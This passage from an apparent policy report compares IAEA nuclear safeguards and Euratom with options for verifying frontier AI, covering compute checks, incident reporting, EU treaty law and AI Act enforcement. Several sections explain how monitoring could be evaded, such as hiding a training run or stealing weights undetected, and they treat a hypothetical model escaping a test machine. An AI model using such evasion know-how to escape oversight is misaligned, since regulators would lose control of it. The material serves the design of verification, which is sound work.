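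The questions also show how much the Commission depends on the companies. According to Foo (2026), officials said in July that both companies had told them about the incidents before the public knew. That reflects well on the companies, but the Commission had to ask how many incidents there were because it has no independent way to count them.

### How IAEA safeguards work

The IAEA also begins with a declaration. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement reports all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities and the design of the facilities that hold it. Each facility then keeps accounts, much as a warehouse does, and lists the type, quantity, form and location of everything in stock. Inspectors compare the books with what they can count and measure:

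material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a storage site begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If the measurements show 109.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for, and inspectors have to work out whether someone removed it or the instruments were slightly off.

They judge such gaps against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The plutonium figure allows for losses in manufacturing, but critics consider it too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg and a skilled designer could manage with less. Even so, having a set quantity lets the IAEA calculate how precisely it has to measure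 and how often it has to visit. For separated plutonium, which a state could turn into a weapon quickly, it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month.

Counting alone does not always achieve this. Japan's Rokkasho plant can separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year at full capacity. A measurement error of 1% would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also put numbered seals on containers and install cameras, which show whether anyone has opened or moved something between visits. During inspections they check the records, count items, use radiation detectors and take samples for analysis. In EU countries, the EU's own nuclear inspectors work alongside them.

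These methods can confirm that a declaration is correct but not that it is complete. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the IAEA visited regularly. Inspectors had been visiting the declared buildings and had no routine right to look in the others.

The IAEA responded in part by starting to use environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and laboratories check the cloths for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The mix of isotopes in a particle reveals how it was processed. In 2003, samples from Iran contained highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared.

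The agency also drew up the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997 that more than 140 states have brought into force. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours' notice. A state can protect commercial or sensitive information through "managed access", for instance by covering a control panel, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. The protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

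### Krawec's 24 tools

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Christina Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's individual tools, whereas most arguments about an "IAEA for AI" compare whole institutions. Krawec listed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and sorted them by whether the information comes from the state's own reports, the agency's activities, or other sources, such as news reports. For each tool, she looked for a counterpart in model development and in computing hardware, then assessed how technically difficult the counterpart would be, whether it needed international cooperation, who would want it, and how soon it could exist.

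Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail. Of these, the Open Source Information System transfers most easily to AI. Twice a day, this database collects news, scientific papers, trade announcements and social media posts about nuclear activities. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts correct the tags. An AI version could follow model releases, patents and chip shipments. She rates its feasibility as high because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

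Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States sometimes tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate. AI developers already do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities, risks and test results. They could also choose to add summaries of the compute they used or of outside audits.

The physical inventory listing, the itemised stock list behind the material accounts, gets a low rating. Its AI counterpart would be a confidential list of the chips, servers, memory and networking equipment in a data centre. Krawec thinks the idea is sound, but nobody has the authority to demand such lists.

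Tools that work with public or volunteered information transfer well because they don't depend on measuring radioactive material. But Krawec's ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much it would catch. A database of public sources would be of little use against a secret training run. The hardware list would be more useful, and it rates low because there is no agency, so its rating is hardly an argument against creating one. The EU could also fill part of the gap, since the Commission can already make providers disclose the compute used for a model on the European market, though it has no comparable right to a list of every chip in an American data centre.

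### Copying a model and hiding a data centre

The main difference between the two technologies is that anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them. The Californian model from the earlier example has 300 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights take up 600 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If a thief copies them, the original stays where it was, so an accountant applying the IAEA's formula would find nothing missing.

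Inspectors can track plutonium because a country needs a reactor to make it and a chemical plant to separate it, and any that is diverted to a bomb workshop will be missing from the store. AI has no equivalent of a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material needed to make a bomb. The physics of a plutonium core does not change, but a compute threshold, the nearest equivalent for AI, goes out of date as algorithms improve.

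Supporters of verification reply that inspectors should watch the hardware, because nobody can copy a chip or a power station. This argument is good for large training runs. If an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second (40% of its peak), training the Californian model in 90 days would take around 11,600 of them. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 16 megawatts, as much as a small town. Very few manufacturers make the chips, the building is visible in satellite images, and the grid operator knows who uses the power.

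However, sixteen megawatts is not unusual for a data centre, so an observer could see the building without knowing what it was computing. A developer willing to take a year could train the same model with about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, and newer chips would need even less power. Running a finished model is much easier to hide than training it. One server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold the stolen copy.

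Researchers have therefore looked for ways to find out what a data centre is doing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups the options by how much cooperation they need. A country can use satellites and its own intelligence without anyone's consent, inspections need the host's approval, and monitoring through hardware needs rules on advanced chips. Scher (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, works through three example policy goals. Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately make pessimistic technical and political assumptions. This is sensible because a method that works only between friendly countries would add little to the voluntary reports that developers already publish.

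In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit published one of the more detailed schemes for checking training runs. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a log of the training run. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, read their fingerprints, and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the logged training produces those weights. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a hidden run used 10% of the chips in a data centre, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰).

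The calculation assumes that the inspectors know about all the chips and that nobody has tampered with the recording, so it faces the same problem of completeness as in Iraq. Training has also become harder to recognise. In reinforcement learning, a model generates huge numbers of answers and developers reinforce the good ones, so much of the work looks like answering customers' queries. Hardware checks could support an agreement on large training runs within a few years if chipmakers cooperated. They could not enforce an agreement on existing models, for which an agency would depend on good security at the laboratories and prompt reports when that security fails.

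### When a developer has to report

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires serious incidents involving models with systemic risk to be reported "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines and adds a category for cybersecurity incidents. Article 73 sets similar deadlines for high-risk systems.

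| What happened | First report under the Code | High-risk systems under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | No separate category |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |

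Under the Code, the time limit for reporting an incident starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company then has to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Reports to the AI Office are confidential, whereas the registry that 400 scientists requested in October would inform other laboratories. It could therefore also include near misses. If a model under test reaches the internet and an engineer disconnects it before it does any damage, the Act's definition probably does not cover the event, but other developers would want to know how the model got out.

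On 9 October, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A company could soon be reporting the same model escape to Washington, Brussels and an international registry while its engineers are still trying to stop it.

A single report could serve the AI Office and the registry if it separated facts from legal categories and stated who may read each part.

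| Information | Why the AI Office needs it | Why the registry needs it | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version; whether it was on sale, in internal use or under test | To decide which duties apply | To warn others who use or test it | Registry members; later the public |
| When the incident began, when staff noticed and when it ended | To check the deadlines | To learn how long such incidents go unnoticed | Registry members; later the public |
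| Organisations and countries affected | To establish the effect on the EU | To alert the right governments | Affected governments; the public sees only the countries |
| Chain of events, network access and root cause | To judge the provider's risk assessment | To help other laboratories close the same gap | Registry members; a summary for the public |
| Software flaws that the model exploited | To assess the continuing danger | To get the flaws repaired | Only those who need it, until a repair exists |
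| Harm in each legal category, including "none" | To apply the Act's definition | To count near misses | Registry members; later the public |
| Corrective measures and remaining risks | To decide whether to demand more | To spread solutions that work | Registry members |

The developer would send the first version by the shortest deadline that applies and fill in the rest later. In a comparable arrangement for nuclear power, countries share detailed reports on events at power plants through a restricted system that the IAEA runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, while the public gets a rating from 0 to 7 on a separate scale. Restricting the details encourages operators to be frank, but it also means outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone has acted on the reports. The AI registry should therefore have a date by which its reports become public.

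### Sharing evaluations across borders

An evaluation is harder to share than an incident report because it can expose how a model works. Testers see system prompts, training methods and source code, which may be trade secrets. Article 78 of the Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have agreed to protect it. The provision does not mention international organisations, so the Commission could not send full evaluation reports to an international AI agency on the same terms.

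Security is a better reason for secrecy than commerce. A report that a model can help someone make a pathogen is useful to every government, but the prompts and answers that prove it would also help a terrorist, as would a list of unpatched software flaws. An agency could receive the test method, the score and the margin of error, and leave the dangerous details with the evaluators. If it did not trust them, it could send its own staff to repeat selected tests on the developer's premises, under something like the IAEA's managed access to protect information the staff did not need to see.

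Evaluators can't test a model if a government stops them from getting it. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but developers give it access voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026). A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic appears to have complied, since it withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and limited it to a group of American organisations.

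The Trump administration dropped the request in October, less than three weeks after the first reports. Its concern was reasonable, because a model that finds software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed theirs. But British systems have flaws too, and the episode showed that a close ally with a capable, well-funded institute could lose early access at another government's request.

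Unlike Britain, the EU can legally demand access to a model on its market, though before August 2026 it too had to rely on goodwill. KFGO quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. The EU has little more leverage than Britain over an unreleased American model. If Washington forbade a company to hand over a model already on sale in Europe, the company would have to break either American or EU rules, or withdraw the product. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that the European Parliament discussed US control over access to frontier models at a hearing with Anthropic in July.

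An agency could ease this problem if its founding treaty barred states from blocking evaluations, or at least limited how long states' own reviews could delay them. The United States would have to accept these terms. Without them, the agency would have to ask for access, as Britain does.

### Checking what companies declare

In November 2026 three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. They also asked the EU to back Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board.

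Some of this verification needs only arithmetic and a few accurate records. Suppose a company declares that it trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the AI Office learns that it used 10,000 H100 chips for 60 days. At 40% of peak speed, the chips would have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold. The declaration could still be true if the chips ran at only 17% of peak speed, but the company would have to explain why they ran so slowly. To check an evaluation result, the office could repeat a random selection of the tests, including some that the provider had not seen in advance.

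The letter's request is therefore realistic, and the Act already contains most of the powers needed. The office would have to pay for more engineers, its own computing capacity and secure facilities, but it would not need a new treaty. The chip records would be harder to check because many of the data centres are in the United States, where the Commission cannot send inspectors on its own authority. Canada's board could help if its members let evaluators into data centres on their territory or agreed to confirm each other's records.

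## How the EU could legally take part in an international agency

Germany, the EU or both would have to sign a treaty before international inspectors could enter a data centre in Frankfurt or compare test results with the AI Office. Who signs would depend on what the treaty covers. Von der Leyen's signature on the September call did not settle this, because the call is a political statement and a Commission President cannot alone commit the EU to a treaty.

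### Who can sign for Europe

Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU conclude an international agreement when, for example, it is likely to affect the EU's common rules or alter their scope. Article 3(2) makes this power exclusive to the extent that an agreement may have that effect, so member states can no longer sign by themselves. The principle goes back to a 1971 judgment of the Court of Justice about the working hours of lorry drivers. An agreement concluded by the EU binds its institutions and all 27 member states.

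In a 2014 case about broadcasters' rights, the Court explained that an agreement can affect common rules without contradicting them, if it concerns an area that they already largely cover. A treaty on testing and incident reporting for general-purpose models on the market would probably qualify, because the AI Act regulates both. A member state such as France could not then join on its own. The EU has a weaker claim to exclusive power over a treaty about AI chips, or about training runs that never lead to a European product, because it has few rules that such a treaty could affect.

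Under Article 218, the Commission recommends negotiations, and the Council authorises them and usually gives the negotiators instructions. The Council later approves signing the agreement and concludes it once the European Parliament has consented. The Council normally decides by qualified majority, so one government could not block a treaty limited to the subject matter of the AI Act.

Once a treaty is in place, the Council still has to approve the EU's position before a treaty body adopts a measure with legal effects. In 2014 the Court applied this rule even to recommendations of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine, which the EU had not joined, because EU wine law incorporated them. The rule would probably also apply to an agency's containment standard if EU law referred to it. The Commission would need the Council's approval even for a non-binding agreement. In 2016 the Court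 annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland without that approval.

An agency might also admit only states, as the IAEA does. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is not a member of the IAEA but addresses its General Conference in its own name, as in EEAS's *EURATOM Statement at the General Debate of the 69th Regular Session* (2025). In 1993 the Court considered a similar problem at the International Labour Organization and concluded that member states could act jointly there on the Community's behalf. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization solved the problem more neatly in 1991 by changing its constitution to let the Community join alongside its member states. On any given question, either the EU casts its members' votes or they vote individually. An AI agency could copy that clause.

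National security is harder to include because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes it the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU could not, for example, open a French defence laboratory to inspectors. A government may also withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. But the Court of Justice held in 2020, in cases about the storage of phone and internet data, that a government cannot avoid EU law merely by invoking national security.

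A treaty covering both commercial models and military laboratories would therefore need to be a mixed agreement, which the EU and its member states sign together, each for the parts within its powers. Mixed agreements are slow because any national parliament that has to approve the treaty can delay it. The EU and Canada signed their trade agreement in 2016 and have applied most of it provisionally since September 2017, but several countries had not ratified it years later. Under an AI treaty, incident reporting could likewise start provisionally while access to sensitive sites waited for ratification.

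### Why an agency could not rule on the AI Act

The Court of Justice has the final word on what EU law means, and it has repeatedly rejected treaties that would have let another body share that role. Any member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask for the Court's opinion before the EU concludes an agreement. If the opinion is negative, the agreement cannot take effect unless negotiators change it or the EU amends its own treaties.

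In 1991 the Court of Justice objected to a proposed court for the European Economic Area, which extends the single market to countries such as Norway. The new court would have interpreted rules worded the same as EU law, and its rulings would have influenced how the EU had to interpret its own rules. In 2014 the Court of Justice stopped the EU from joining the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the Strasbourg human rights court might have had to decide whether the EU or a member state was responsible for a violation.

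The Court was more accommodating in 2019, when it approved the investment tribunals in the trade agreement with Canada. Those tribunals interpret only the agreement and treat EU law as a fact. They cannot annul an EU measure or question the level of public protection it is meant to provide.

An agency could work within the same limits. Suppose its inspectors discover that a developer in Paris left a test machine connected to the internet. They could find that the developer had broken the agency's containment standard. The Commission could use their report as evidence, but the inspectors could not bind it to a finding that the developer had breached Article 55 of the AI Act. The agency also should not decide whether France or the EU was to blame.

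Copying the agency's standard into the AI Act would bring back the problem from 1991. If the agency later interpreted its own text, it would in effect be telling the EU what the identical text in the AI Act meant. The Court would have to remain free to read that text differently, so developers could eventually face two interpretations of the same sentence. A committee that discussed such differences and proposed amendments would help, as long as its conclusions did not bind the Court.

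### Euratom and the IAEA

Europe has already connected its own nuclear inspectorate to a global one. Six countries founded Euratom in 1957 to build up a nuclear industry. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein's article in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) gives two reasons for inspections. The United States, then the main supplier of nuclear material, insisted that its exports stay traceable and in civilian use, and some also saw inspections as a way to keep West Germany from building a bomb. The treaty therefore allowed the European Commission to send inspectors with access "at all times" to relevant places, data and people. If an operator refuses entry, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days.

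The Non-Proliferation Treaty then made the same plants subject to IAEA inspection. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, Japan and the Community's states without nuclear weapons objected during the 1967 negotiations to inspections that nuclear-armed states would not have to accept. Their objection failed, but the Community's members secured the option of negotiating with the IAEA as a group, which let them keep Euratom.

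The result was an agreement between seven states, Euratom and the IAEA, published as INFCIRC/193 in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973). It took effect in 1977. Operators report to the Commission, which keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA a monthly list of changes. The IAEA must take "due account" of how effective Euratom's system is. Both sides must avoid "unnecessary duplication", but the IAEA can still make its own measurements. A liaison committee deals with practical problems, and arbitrators can settle disputes, although nobody has ever asked them to.

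The two organisations soon began duplicating each other's work. The IAEA could not simply accept Euratom's findings, since other countries would have asked why Europeans were allowed to inspect themselves. At plants with less sensitive material, an equal number of IAEA inspectors watched Euratom's inspectors at work. At plants that handled fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the two formed joint teams. *Safeguards in the European Union*, by Thorstensen and Chitumbo, estimates that in 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples for its laboratories and Euratom probably took at least as many, about twice what they needed between them. Each was also developing its own video surveillance system.

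According to *How Euratom evaluates five years new partnership approach IAEA*, a joint review in 1991 found that the IAEA's effort in the Community was far greater than elsewhere and wasted its resources. A 1992 statement to the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, called the duplication "difficult to justify".

On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European Commissioner for energy, signed the New Partnership Approach. Its main principle was "one job, one person": one inspector would do a task and both organisations would use the result, after quality checks. They would also share laboratories, training and research, and replace some visits with cameras and other equipment. At an ordinary power reactor, they would check the full stock once a year and make three shorter visits, each of which a single inspector from either organisation could carry out.

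Thorstensen and Chitumbo, who both worked for the IAEA, reported its inspection effort in person-days. A person-day is one inspector's work for one day.

| Where | IAEA person-days a year before | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All sites in the states concerned | About 3,000 | About 1,200 |
| A uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| A plant making fuel from plutonium and uranium | About 650 | 330 |
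| Another plant of that kind | About 410 | 290 |

The partnership accounts for only part of the overall 60% fall, because two large facilities closed in the same period and the plant in the third row was not fully operating. The German plant is better evidence, since Thorstensen and Chitumbo attribute its saving to fewer visits and to sending one inspector for interim inspections. The IAEA used some of the time it saved for work in the former Soviet republics.

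Blix told the IAEA's Board in June 1992 that members would accept a genuine partnership but not "a delegation of our safeguards tasks". His condition was that the IAEA see all the necessary information and reach its own conclusions.

The balance shifted again in 2004, when the Additional Protocol for these states took effect. CORDIS's *EU confirms commitment to the strengthening of nuclear safeguards* describes how the Commission and the governments negotiated it with the IAEA, along with protocols for France and Britain. The protocol is mainly meant to find undeclared activities, which Euratom does not routinely look for. Member states therefore report directly on matters such as research without nuclear material and their ten-year plans, while the Commission reports on uranium mines. Mildenstein writes that the Community only passes on information in much of this work.

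The two systems can still help each other. IAEA inspectors using the protocol discovered material in one member state that the operator had recorded as used up or discarded. The Commission, rather than the IAEA, took enforcement action, issuing a formal warning in June 2021. Timing still causes some friction. The IAEA gives only 24 to 48 hours' notice for certain inspections, and Euratom has to take part, so Euratom keeps inspectors on standby.

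### Nuclear-armed France

France was outside the 1973 agreement because it was a nuclear-weapon state. *BREXATOM* (2019) reports that Britain, then also in the Community, made a voluntary agreement that took effect in August 1978, the first by any nuclear-weapon state. The European Commission records that France, Euratom and the IAEA signed a similar one on 27 July 1978. Under such agreements, the IAEA can inspect only facilities that the state has opened to it.

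Euratom's rules make no such exception for France. The Commission inspects French civil material as it does that of other member states, and its inspections in France far outnumber the IAEA's, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur. Material that France has set aside for defence is exempt once processing for that purpose begins. European inspectors can therefore visit a reprocessing plant in Normandy, but they do not inspect weapons sites.

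The European inspectorate covers more of France's civil industry than the global one does, and the arrangement has lasted more than 40 years without a common rule on weapons. An AI treaty could similarly separate civil from military uses. This division would be harder to police, because a company could quietly copy a commercial model onto a military network.

### What the AI Office could borrow

The reporting channel would transfer well to AI. A developer could send one file to the AI Office, which would check it and pass the relevant parts to the agency. The "one job, one person" principle would also transfer well. If an AI Office evaluator tested whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, an agency inspector could examine the complete logs and repeat a few tests instead of rerunning them all. The agency would still draw its own conclusion, as Blix required. The 2021 case suggests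 a sensible way to share the work, in which international inspectors find a problem and the Commission uses its legal powers to correct it.

But Euratom had advantages that the AI Office lacks. Its treaty expressly allows agreements with international organisations and requires the Commission to make sure users of nuclear material comply with those agreements. By 1973 Euratom's inspectors had about 13 years of experience, whereas the AI Office's evaluation unit is small and new. Thorstensen and Chitumbo credited the inspectors' technical capacity with making the partnership workable.

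Where models are trained matters even more. Euratom's inspectors visit the European plants that hold nuclear material. A joint team could visit Mistral in Paris, but it could not enter the American data centres where most leading models are trained unless the United States signed its own agreement.

The 2004 protocol also points to a risk for the AI Office's role. An AI agency would most want to find secret training runs and dangerous unreleased models, where the office's authority is weakest. Unless the EU extended that authority, the agency would have to arrange inspections for them with the member states, and the office would do little more than forward documents.

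### Vehicle rules and the Council of Europe's AI convention

The EU already lets a UN body in Geneva write many of its rules for cars. Under a 1958 UN agreement, which the EU joined in 1998, governments adopt technical regulations on matters such as brakes and lights. If one country approves a type of headlamp under a regulation, the other countries that apply it must accept the approval. EU law lists the UN regulations a car must meet before anyone can sell it. One of them requires manufacturers to manage the risk of cyberattacks, and it has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024.

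The EU has kept control over which vehicle regulations it applies under the 1958 agreement. The Commission votes in Geneva for the member states, on a position the Council has approved, and the EU can decline to apply a new regulation if it objects in time. An AI agency's containment standard could enter EU law in the same way. However, international approval has worked mainly among governments that already believed in government approval. The United States has never joined the 1958 agreement, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

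The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, offers a looser model. Its 2024 convention on AI requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, but lets them choose how to deal with private companies. The European Parliament consented in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

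The EU declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" instead. None of the EU's 27 members has signed separately, which fits the view that the AI Act has given the EU exclusive competence over this subject.

The convention was not in force on 23 October 2026. It had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database. To enter into force, the Council of Europe explains, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a three-month waiting period. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

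The declaration was easy to make because the convention sets broad principles and does not provide for inspectors. The EU could not comply with a detailed rule on testing unreleased models by relying on a law that may not cover such models.

### Three designs and the laws they would change

All three of the designs below would need an agreement under Article 218, and a mixed one if they reached into defence.

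| Design | What the agency would do | EU law that would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct supervision | Inspect and test companies' models, and give developers orders | Article 88 of the AI Act, which gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models; Article 78 on confidentiality; new rules on appeals. Perhaps the EU treaties, if orders took effect without a decision by the Commission |
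| Jurisdictional certification | Audit governments' regulatory systems | Nothing, if the AI Office only uses foreign test results as evidence. The chapter on general-purpose models, if certification brought a presumption of conformity or became a condition of sale |
| Joint inspection | Send inspectors to work with the AI Office | Articles 78 and 92, to share files and give agency staff a role of their own; new powers over unreleased models and data centres |

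Direct supervision, which OpenAI proposed in 2023, would be the fastest way to deal with a dangerous model but the hardest to fit into EU law. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a company might have nowhere to challenge an order. In the Kadi case of 2008, the Court of Justice struck down an EU measure that the Security Council had required against a man on a UN terrorism list, because he had not had a fair chance to defend himself. The court would hardly be more lenient about an AI agency. In a workable version, the agency would recommend orders and the Commission would issue them, and companies could appeal to the EU's courts. This would protect companies but be slower than direct supervision.

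*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, proposes jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organization would check whether a country's laws meet agreed minimum standards and whether its regulator enforces them. The regulator, not the organisation, would deal with companies. In civil aviation, an international body similarly audits the national authorities that license airlines. The paper also proposes backing the certificates with trade restrictions.

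This design fits the Court's limits best, because the agency would never apply the AI Act to a company. It would have to certify the EU as a whole, since the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models and there would be little to audit at France's regulator. The EU already assesses other countries in a similar way under its data protection law, where the Commission decides whether a country's protection is adequate before personal data can flow there freely. The Court struck down the Commission's adequacy decisions on the United States in 2015 and 2020, so a certificate from an agency would not keep the Court from examining the substance.

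A good regulator can still approve a bad product. Europe's aviation authority relied heavily on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, it carried out its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. Defence is also hard to audit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found military and security exclusions like the AI Act's in many of the countries it studied, and notes that the separate rules are often unpublished. In those cases, an auditor could not tell whether a country had secret rules or no rules at all.

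For joint inspection, the EU would have to amend Article 92 to give the agency's inspectors a separate mandate. The article already lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and these could include people from the agency. But they would be working on the Commission's behalf and under its confidentiality rules, so they could not report freely to the agency. This would be the reverse of the delegation Blix refused, because the agency, as the IAEA's counterpart, would lend out its staff and reach no conclusions of its own.

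The designs can also be combined. Certification suits models from abroad, and joint inspection suits laboratories and data centres in Europe.

### One model under the certification design

Take the Californian model from the earlier examples, trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the United States and the EU have both joined a certification agency. A US federal regulator supervises large training runs, and the agency has audited this regulator and certified the United States. The EU has not changed the AI Act, so the AI Office may treat American results only as evidence.

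The developer declares the training run to the US regulator, which inspects the isolation of the test machines. Even with the certificate, the developer must notify the Commission.

After the model is trained, the US regulator runs 200 tests to check whether the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks or tries to escape control. The regulator sends the results to the AI Office under a confidentiality arrangement. The agency receives a record that the evaluation took place and a short account of the method, which it needs to audit the regulator.

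The AI Office repeats 20 of the tests, chosen at random, and looks for what the Americans left out. If they tested the model's safeguards only in English, for instance, the developer then tests them in Polish, Greek and other European languages, because Article 55 requires it to address systemic risks in the EU. The developer also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, neither of which the agency's minimum standards cover.

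The developer can then release the model in the EU without prior approval, as it can today. It avoids most of a second round of testing, and the AI Office learns about the model's development from a regulator that could visit the laboratory.

Now suppose the model's safeguards fail in Polish a month after release. The Commission can require the developer to fix them or restrict the model in the EU, even if the US regulator disagrees. It tells the agency, which examines why the regulator missed the problem and whether the safeguards also fail in other languages. The agency might ask the regulator for better tests or, if it refused, withdraw the American certificate. Withdrawing the certificate would not take the model off the EU market. The Commission would still have to decide whether to do that under the AI Act, and the developer could challenge its decision in the EU's courts.

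## What happens when a company or a state refuses

The Commission could punish the developer in that example directly if it refused to fix its safeguards in Polish. But if the US regulator refused to improve its tests, the agency would depend on other governments to pressure the United States.

### The Commission's powers over a company

The AI Act lets the Commission put increasing pressure on a provider of general-purpose models. The table lists these powers in the order they appear in the Act, though the Commission can skip steps.

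| Power | When the Commission can use it | Announced use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | To assess whether the provider complies | Yes |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | If the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | None |
| Require changes (Article 93) | If "necessary and appropriate"; to reduce a systemic risk, only after an evaluation has raised serious concern | None |
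| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | If "necessary and appropriate" | None |
| Fine the provider (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach, once the provider has had a chance to respond | None |

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains that such requests come before any formal investigation, so the office has used only the mildest of its powers. Uuk reports that the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November want it to use stronger ones, up to removing models from the market.

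A company reluctant to be evaluated is more likely to give testers a slow connection with missing features than to refuse openly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) addresses this by letting the European Commission demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights and the machines it runs on. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers were doing.

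Under Article 93, the European Commission can tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but the provision does not mention the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. The Commission must evaluate a model before it can make the provider reduce a systemic risk. Article 93 does not require an evaluation before the Commission has a model withdrawn, so the harsher remedy formally requires less preparation. In practice, a court would probably expect the Commission to explain why a milder measure would not have worked. The provider can also offer to fix the problem itself, and the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

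The implementing regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is preliminary evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. A company might argue in court that the Commission gave itself this power, because Article 93 does not mention interim orders. The Commission could reply that the article already lets it restrict a model.

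### A fine of up to €900 million

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion:

3% × €30 billion = €900 million

For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million. The percentage sets the maximum only when turnover is above €500 million.

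The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow it at least 21 days to reply. It then sets the fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and must take account of commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Other breaches of the Act come under Article 99, which national authorities mostly enforce. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* lists the maximum fines under that article as 7% of turnover or €35 million for a prohibited practice, and 3% or €15 million if, for example, the provider of the hiring program ignores its duties.

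A fine of €900 million equals 11 days of turnover for the company in the example. If it expected a month's head start on its rivals to be worth more, it might skip the tests and pay the fine. Losing the European market would be a stronger deterrent. If a fifth of the company's turnover came from the EU, withdrawal would cost it €6 billion a year.

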